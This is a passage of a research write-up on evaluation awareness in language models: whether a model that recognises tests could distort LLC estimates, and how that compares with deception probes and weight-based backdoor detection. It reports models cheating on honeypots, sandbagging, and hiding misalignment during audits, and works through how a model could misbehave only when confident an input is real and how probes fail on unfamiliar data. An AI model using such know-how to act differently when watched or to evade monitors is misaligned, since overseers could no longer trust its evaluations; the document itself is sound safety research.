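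### Changing the recognition and measuring the behaviour

In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem find a linear direction in the activations that correlates with awareness of a test, steer the model towards or away from it, and measure the resulting behaviour. Li and colleagues cite this experiment and others by Hua and colleagues and by Anthropic, and conclude that steering along such directions, or removing them, changes safety-relevant behaviour.

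The change can make a model look better or worse. Abdelnabi and Salem describe some models that aim to pass the test and others that comply more readily with harmful requests because the requests seem to have no real consequences. In the second case, test results could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

These experiments matter for loss-landscape measurements because a model's weights produce its activations. If pushing the activations in some direction changes the outputs, then any weight change that pushes the activations equally far in that direction also changes the outputs. The loss on those inputs then usually depends on the weights the model uses to recognise the test. But steering often uses a large push, so the loss could still be almost flat at the trained weights, as with the sigmoid switch in the theory section.

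A simpler intervention is to tell the model that it's being tested. peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, which is a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line at the start, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%.

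The result also suggests that the newer model hadn't fully recognised the honeypot on its own, since otherwise the extra line would have changed little. The model almost never cheated on most of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary benchmark whose grading had an accidental flaw. A model that spots planted temptations would behave this way, although a single task is weak evidence. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments.

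### Which estimation data a model could recognise

Alignment scenarios that researchers write themselves are probably the easiest to recognise. Fortune reports that Sonnet 4.5 was most suspicious when a scenario was unusual, and that Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that small errors, such as inconsistent replies from a simulated tool, can also reveal that a scenario is a test.

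Anthropic has since based some scenarios on real internal transcripts and added realistic infrastructure. But the company warns in its August 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Models can also recognise public benchmarks because the questions and answers leak onto the web. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

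Whether a model appears to recognise a benchmark can depend on the question it is asked. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from SWE-bench, which uses software tasks, and GDPval, which uses tasks from paid work. Its answer was almost never "test" when the question was about the motivation behind the transcripts, but it was "test" at least 89% of the time when the question was about their origin. A model can apparently classify a task as realistic and still identify it as coming from a benchmark, and it's unclear which judgement would affect how it handles the task.

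Many of the LLC estimates in earlier sections use pretraining text, which researchers only score token by token. The studies above don't test whether a model recognises text used this way. In the closest test, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, models classify short excerpts as evaluation or deployment, according to Li and colleagues. The model is still asked about the excerpt, which doesn't happen when text is only scored.

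When a standard language model scores a text, it predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it can't respond to a clue that comes later. If recognition distorts an estimate, the effect should appear only after the first few tokens of each text, once enough clues have accumulated. Researchers could check this by splitting the estimate by token position and comparing the pattern with one from similar text that the model has no reason to recognise.

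A plain document has no obvious mark of a test, but it's easy to distinguish from deployment input. A deployed assistant usually receives input in a fixed format, with instructions and markers that separate the user's words from its own. An encyclopedia page without this format would be unusual, so the model might process it differently even if it doesn't recognise that it is being measured.

Recorded deployment traffic is the hardest data for a model to recognise. If researchers feed the network exactly the tokens it received in real use, nothing in the input can reveal the replay, and the unperturbed network does the same computation as before, apart from tiny numerical differences. This no longer holds if they shorten the conversation, remove names or change the format, because the edits could serve as clues.

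It also requires traffic from the same model, which doesn't exist before release. Using another model's conversations is a problem because the model that produced a session affects whether it is judged to be a test. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions that the same six had produced. The average score, where 1 means that every answer favoured a test, was 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus and 0.60 for those with Gemini models. The model that had produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores, mainly through its writing style. Replacing up to the last nine messages with the judging model's own didn't remove the effect.

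### Recognising deployment instead of tests

A model that misbehaves only in deployment doesn't have to recognise the estimation data. It could behave well by default and change only when it has strong evidence that it's in real use. It would then process the estimation data normally, and the measurement would be undistorted but would leave out the misbehaviour. Real use can also contain evidence that no one could have put in a test, such as news of events that happened after the measurement.

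With an AUROC of 0.89, such a model would make many mistakes if it had to classify every input, but it could choose to misbehave only when it is confident that an input is real. Suppose that its confidence that an input is real follows one bell curve for tests and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for real use. The table shows how often it would misbehave in real use if it set its threshold high enough to misbehave on only 1% or 0.1% of tests.

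| AUROC | Real inputs affected, if 1% of tests are | Real inputs affected, if 0.1% of tests are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.89 | 28% | 9% |

At an AUROC of 0.89, a model that moves from the lower threshold to the higher one loses about two-thirds of its opportunities to act. In the two-block example, the same move cuts the behaviour's contribution to the LLC estimate more than fivefold, from 5.00 to 0.91. Greater caution therefore shrinks the behaviour's contribution to the estimate by a larger factor than it shrinks the behaviour itself. The table assumes bell curves, and its AUROCs come from models that were asked to make the distinction, so it illustrates this asymmetry but doesn't predict what any model will do.

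An argument about audits from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also applies here. If models often know when they are being audited and can then strategically hide their misalignment, an audit that finds no misalignment is weak evidence that there is none. The organisation suggests measuring those abilities directly to decide how much to trust an audit.

Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake by treating real people as part of a test. A model with that bias would rarely identify deployment with confidence, so it would tend to behave in deployment as it does in tests. That is reassuring only if it behaves well in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's output describes the situation as simulated.

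### When recognition appears in training

Most evidence on when models start to recognise tests comes from the later stages of training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite a 2026 finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that, during reinforcement learning meant only to improve its capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being tested. Such reasoning can therefore emerge without training on safety tests. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for working out how its answers will be graded.

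Estimates from before this stage, such as those Hoogland and colleagues made during pretraining, should be less distorted, though they aren't completely safe. A network can learn during pretraining what a well-known benchmark looks like. If a model says more often that it recognises its data, that may also partly reflect a growing habit of saying so rather than better recognition.

Early checkpoints can't replace a measurement of the finished model, because they leave out whatever forms later. If recognition and a hidden behaviour develop in the same stage, there may be no checkpoint that has the behaviour without the recognition. An early estimate is more useful as a baseline. Researchers could estimate the LLC on test questions and on matched real requests at every checkpoint, and track recognition separately with a probe. If the two LLCs diverge as recognition grows, recognition may be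 distorting the estimates, but reinforcement learning also changes the model's skills and confidence, which could cause the same divergence.

Steering offers a cleaner comparison because it needs only one checkpoint. Researchers could estimate the LLC on the test questions, suppress the model's internal recognition of the test, and estimate it again with the same questions and random noise. Suppressing any activation pattern might move the network away from a minimum, so they would also need to test unrelated patterns of the same size. If the estimate shifted only when the recognition pattern was suppressed, that would be direct evidence that recognition distorts it.

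## Comparison with activation probes and with measurements that need no data

A model that can change an activation probe's output when it recognises a test may not be able to change a loss-landscape measurement as easily. The two methods measure different things, so the model would have to alter different things to distort each result.

### What each measurement reads

The simplest activation probe computes a score

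$$s(x) = v \cdot a(x; w^*) + b,$$

where $a(x; w^*)$ is the list of activations that the trained network produces on input $x$. Researchers choose the direction $v$ and the constant $b$ by fitting them to labelled examples. The score depends on a single input and a single setting of the weights. An LLC estimate depends on losses, which it averages over a whole dataset and many nearby settings of the weights.

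A model can change the probe's score just by moving its activations along $v$, and its answers can stay the same if later layers make little use of that direction. The LLC estimate depends on activations only through the network's outputs, so it stays the same if a change in the activations doesn't affect the outputs at the trained weights or at any nearby weights. To shift the estimate, the model has to change how fast the loss rises around the trained weights, for example by answering with greater confidence.

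Averaging over the dataset also limits how much the estimate changes when a model recognises some of the data. Suppose a model recognises a tenth of the estimation data, and this halves the per-input LLC on those examples. If nothing else changes, the overall estimate falls by only 5%, but a probe could give a misleading score on every input the model recognised. However, averaging dilutes the effect of a rare hidden behaviour just as much, whereas a probe can flag one strange input in a million if someone runs it on that input.

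| | Activation probe | LLC estimate | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Activations on one input | Losses on a dataset, at many nearby weights | The weights |
| What the researcher chooses | Training examples and inputs to monitor | Estimation data | Usually a set of reference networks |
| Labels | Whether each example has the property | Right answers or the model's own predictions | Whether each reference network has a backdoor |
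| Cost | Very low once trained | Often thousands of gradient steps | Usually low once trained |

### Labels and cost

Labelling a model's answer as deceptive is much harder than labelling a request as a cyberattack, which experts can do fairly easily. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. A model told to play a dishonest character may simply be following instructions. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. Without clear examples, no one can check whether a deception probe works on the cases that matter most.

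An LLC estimate doesn't need labels for deception, and it doesn't always need right answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* measures how far the predictions of a perturbed copy differ from those of the trained network:

$$K(w) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y \mid x, w^*)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x, w^*)}{p(y \mid x, w)}.$$

This quantity is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so the trained weights are an exact minimum whatever inputs the researcher uses. That makes it suitable for recorded user requests, which often have no single right answer.

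If the model is sandbagging, using its own predictions makes its deliberately bad answers the standard for comparison. The estimate then can't turn negative, which would have been a warning sign, so a researcher who suspects sandbagging should also compute the estimate with the right answers. Using the model's predictions also doesn't remove the effect of confidence. In the two-label formula for the Hessian, replacing the label $y_i$ with the prediction $p_i$ removes the second term but leaves the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

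LLC estimates need no labels, but an LLC of 300 doesn't indicate whether any of the network's mechanisms serve deception. The estimates also take a lot of computation. Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 gradient steps for each estimate on a model with only 3 million weights. A probe, by contrast, reuses activations that the model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as classifiers based on language models.

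### How probes perform on unfamiliar data

A probe's weak point is its training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, using three kinds of deception. In the first, the model is prompted to give false answers to factual questions. In the second, it plays a deceptive character. The third consists of statements from the MASK benchmark that contradict the model's apparent beliefs. The table gives the probes' AUROC on the largest model, which has 27 billion weights.

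| Probe trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on roleplay | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe is almost perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on and mostly poor on the others. Across all four model sizes, the AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of deception ranged from 0.147, which is worse than guessing, to 0.874.

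The probes also did worse when the model's style changed. When it answered like a pirate or in Shakespearean English, for example, probes on the largest model did no better than guessing. Kumar then added four styles to the probes' training data and tested them on four others. The average AUROC recovered to 0.979 for the model with 4 billion weights and 0.983 for the largest. The activations had contained the necessary information, but the original training data had been too narrow for the probes to learn to use it.

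Even a perfect score can be misleading. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled as false answers, the model may have answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probes flagged these examples as reliably as real lies, so they may have learned to recognise prompts that ask for deception. Such probes would be of little use against a model that deceives without being asked.

*Rift* (2026) reports more optimistic results. It describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points, so that a probe built on one model can be used on another with different internal coordinates. A probe built on a Qwen model detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and probes also transferred between ways of eliciting lies. However, transfer between model families was more fragile once the researchers controlled for prompt length.

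Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem with long inputs. Their probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests hidden in long prompts filled with code.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
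| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over any 10-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

A short attack barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens, much as a rare behaviour barely changes an average over a dataset. Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Searching for the most suspicious window worked nearly as well without such training. However, one variant that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

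A probe that reads more of a model's internals doesn't necessarily generalize better. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how many layers an auditor's lie detector could read in four language models. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, but additional layers mattered much less. On kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, reading more layers sometimes made the detector worse, while making the detector larger kept improving it.

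An LLC estimate has no training examples to overfit, so it can't fail in quite this way. But it describes only the data used to estimate it, so applying it to other inputs is a similar mistake.

### Are loss-landscape measurements harder to shift?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that developers can train models so that activation monitors miss a behaviour. Their loss traces still exposed a backdoor hidden in this way, which is the best evidence that measurements based on nearby weights are harder to mislead. According to the theory, this is because a coordinated response would have to survive changes to the weights that produce it.

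However, that training targeted activations, so the result shows only that the two methods miss different things. Researchers have repeatedly tried to defeat probes, but no one seems to have published an attempt to defeat loss traces or LLC estimates. Attackers who knew about CLIBE, the aimed search for backdoors in text classifiers, had some success against it. Ordinary training can also shift a practical LLC estimate just by changing the model's confidence.

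The theoretical argument also depends on how far SGLD moves the weights. *Bridging* found that, in a model with a billion weights, standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The resulting copies may no longer recognise the data, but they also reveal little about how the trained model works. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on how SGLD moved the weights. If the movements are small enough, the estimate depends mainly on the curvature at the trained weights, so a model could shift it without controlling the loss across a wide neighbourhood.

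*Bridging* deals with this by perturbing one component at a time and keeping only weights that preserve the model's predictions. That makes the measurement more relevant to the trained model, but the method hasn't been tried on a model that recognises tests. So far, there is better evidence that the two methods fail in different ways than that loss landscapes have a general advantage.

### Statistics computed from the weights alone

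A model can't recognise the data if there are none. Some methods for finding backdoors look only at the weights and never run the network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

Most of these methods work as follows:

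1. Arrange the weights of each layer as a matrix.
2. Compute summary numbers, such as the mean, the largest weight and the singular values.
3. Train a classifier on these numbers, using networks already labelled as clean or backdoored.
4. Apply the classifier to the network under test.

A matrix's singular values, together called its spectrum, measure how strongly it amplifies inputs along different perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer's singular values go up to 3, and a backdoor amplifies the trigger by a factor of 5 along a direction the layer otherwise hardly uses. The largest singular value becomes 5, which stands out. In a deeper network, four layers that each amplify the trigger by 1.5 would have about the same total effect, and none of them would look unusual.

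A simpler method applies to classifiers whose final layer receives no negative inputs. A backdoored network has to assign its target label to almost any image that contains the trigger, so the weights leading to that label tend to have an unusually large sum. A standard outlier test can detect this without reference networks, although a collection of labelled networks helps set the threshold.

One set of weight statistics had an AUROC of at least 0.95 in five of seven TrojAI test rounds. Those five covered malware detection, language and game-like environments. The AUROC was 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in a third malware round. A linear classifier applied directly to the weights scored 0.99 on image recognition but 0.52 on object detection, where the best competing method reached 0.93.

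Comparing weights directly is difficult because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights by size solves this, and it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers trained from random starting weights. For some networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, sorting made detection worse, probably because their neurons were already aligned and their order carried useful information. Rescaling a neuron's weights causes a similar problem because it can alter the singular values without changing the function or the exact LLC.

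This approach depends on the choice of reference networks instead of the choice of estimation data. In one controlled test with images of clothing, 20 labelled networks were enough for an AUROC above 0.95, and detection still worked when the test networks had a different trigger from the labelled ones. But the networks were small and closely matched. No one has a labelled collection of frontier models that do and don't behave differently when tested, so the approach is hard to apply to frontier models, where it would be most useful.

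Network size is another obstacle. Reese and colleagues found that detection tended to get worse as networks grew, although larger networks have more features and so require more training examples. They warn that an attacker can shape the weights to avoid detection, and that a high score doesn't reveal the trigger. In the later rounds, which used larger models, methods that try to reconstruct the trigger were arguably more successful, but they require running the network.

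Some features listed as weight statistics depend on data. Reese and colleagues say that weight analysis doesn't require running the network on any inputs, yet their list includes the spectrum of the Hessian, which depends on the choice of inputs and labels. Gradients also depend on both. In an image-classification round, a method that used only weights had an AUROC of 0.68, while a related method that used gradients on triggered inputs reached 0.90. On a difficult object-detection round, the gradient method scored 0.51, possibly because its inputs didn't activate the triggers.

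### Choices open to an evaluator

Weight statistics aren't yet a practical alternative for large models, so an evaluator has to choose the estimation data carefully and check the result. The main options address different problems.

| Choice | Problem it addresses | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deployment traffic | Both | Used with probes, but apparently not to test for distortion of an LLC |
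| Several datasets, same weights | Omission, and distortion with a control network | Ordinary and backdoored networks |
| Per-input loss traces | Omission | Mislabelled images and planted backdoors |
| Gradient and starting loss | Distortion | Ordinary networks, not sandbagging models |
| Early checkpoints | Distortion, as a baseline | Ordinary development during training |

Deployment traffic is the best starting point because it is realistic and hard to recognise as a test, though a sample can still miss rare behaviour. Traffic from one product may also differ from traffic elsewhere, so Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on a different Google product from the one used in training. Outside evaluators also have to trust what the developer gives them. In a related experiment with 1,500 small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect when a developer had reported the response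 to a different input, and access to the classifiers' internals was decisive.

**Comparing datasets at fixed weights** could reveal distortion if the evaluator also has a control network. The evaluator could present the same questions in two styles, as a benchmark and as ordinary user messages. Kumar's results suggest using several styles of each kind, because a single pair of styles could differ for reasons unrelated to testing. No one seems to have run this experiment.

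Per-input traces keep the few unusual inputs in a large dataset from being hidden among the rest, but each input tested is another chance for a false alarm. A test that wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs will produce about 100 false alarms in a sample of 10,000, so someone has to investigate what the flagged inputs have in common.

**Checking the gradient and the starting loss** is cheap and should accompany every estimate. A large gradient shows that the network isn't at the minimum that the definition of the LLC in *Patterning* requires. By Cai's formula for directions without curvature, keeping the resulting error below 1 requires a slope $g$ with

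$$\lVert g\rVert < \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{n\beta}.$$

The limit is about 0.003 with the settings of the two-block example and 1.7 with those reported for Pythia-6.9B. Neither this check nor a comparison of starting losses detects a model that gives its normal answers through a different mechanism.

**Early checkpoints** can provide a baseline from before the model learned to recognise tests, but changes in geometry are hard to interpret. *Bridging* followed 144 components through 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task, and measured each component's importance by removing its output. Between adjacent checkpoints, changes in importance had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the trace of the component's Fisher matrix, a close relative of the Hessian. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. An estimate of the number of constrained directions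 was more specific to each component, but it didn't track the growth of components that already belonged to the bracket-matching circuit. A hidden mechanism that grows inside an existing component could therefore be hard to spot even with a complete set of checkpoints.
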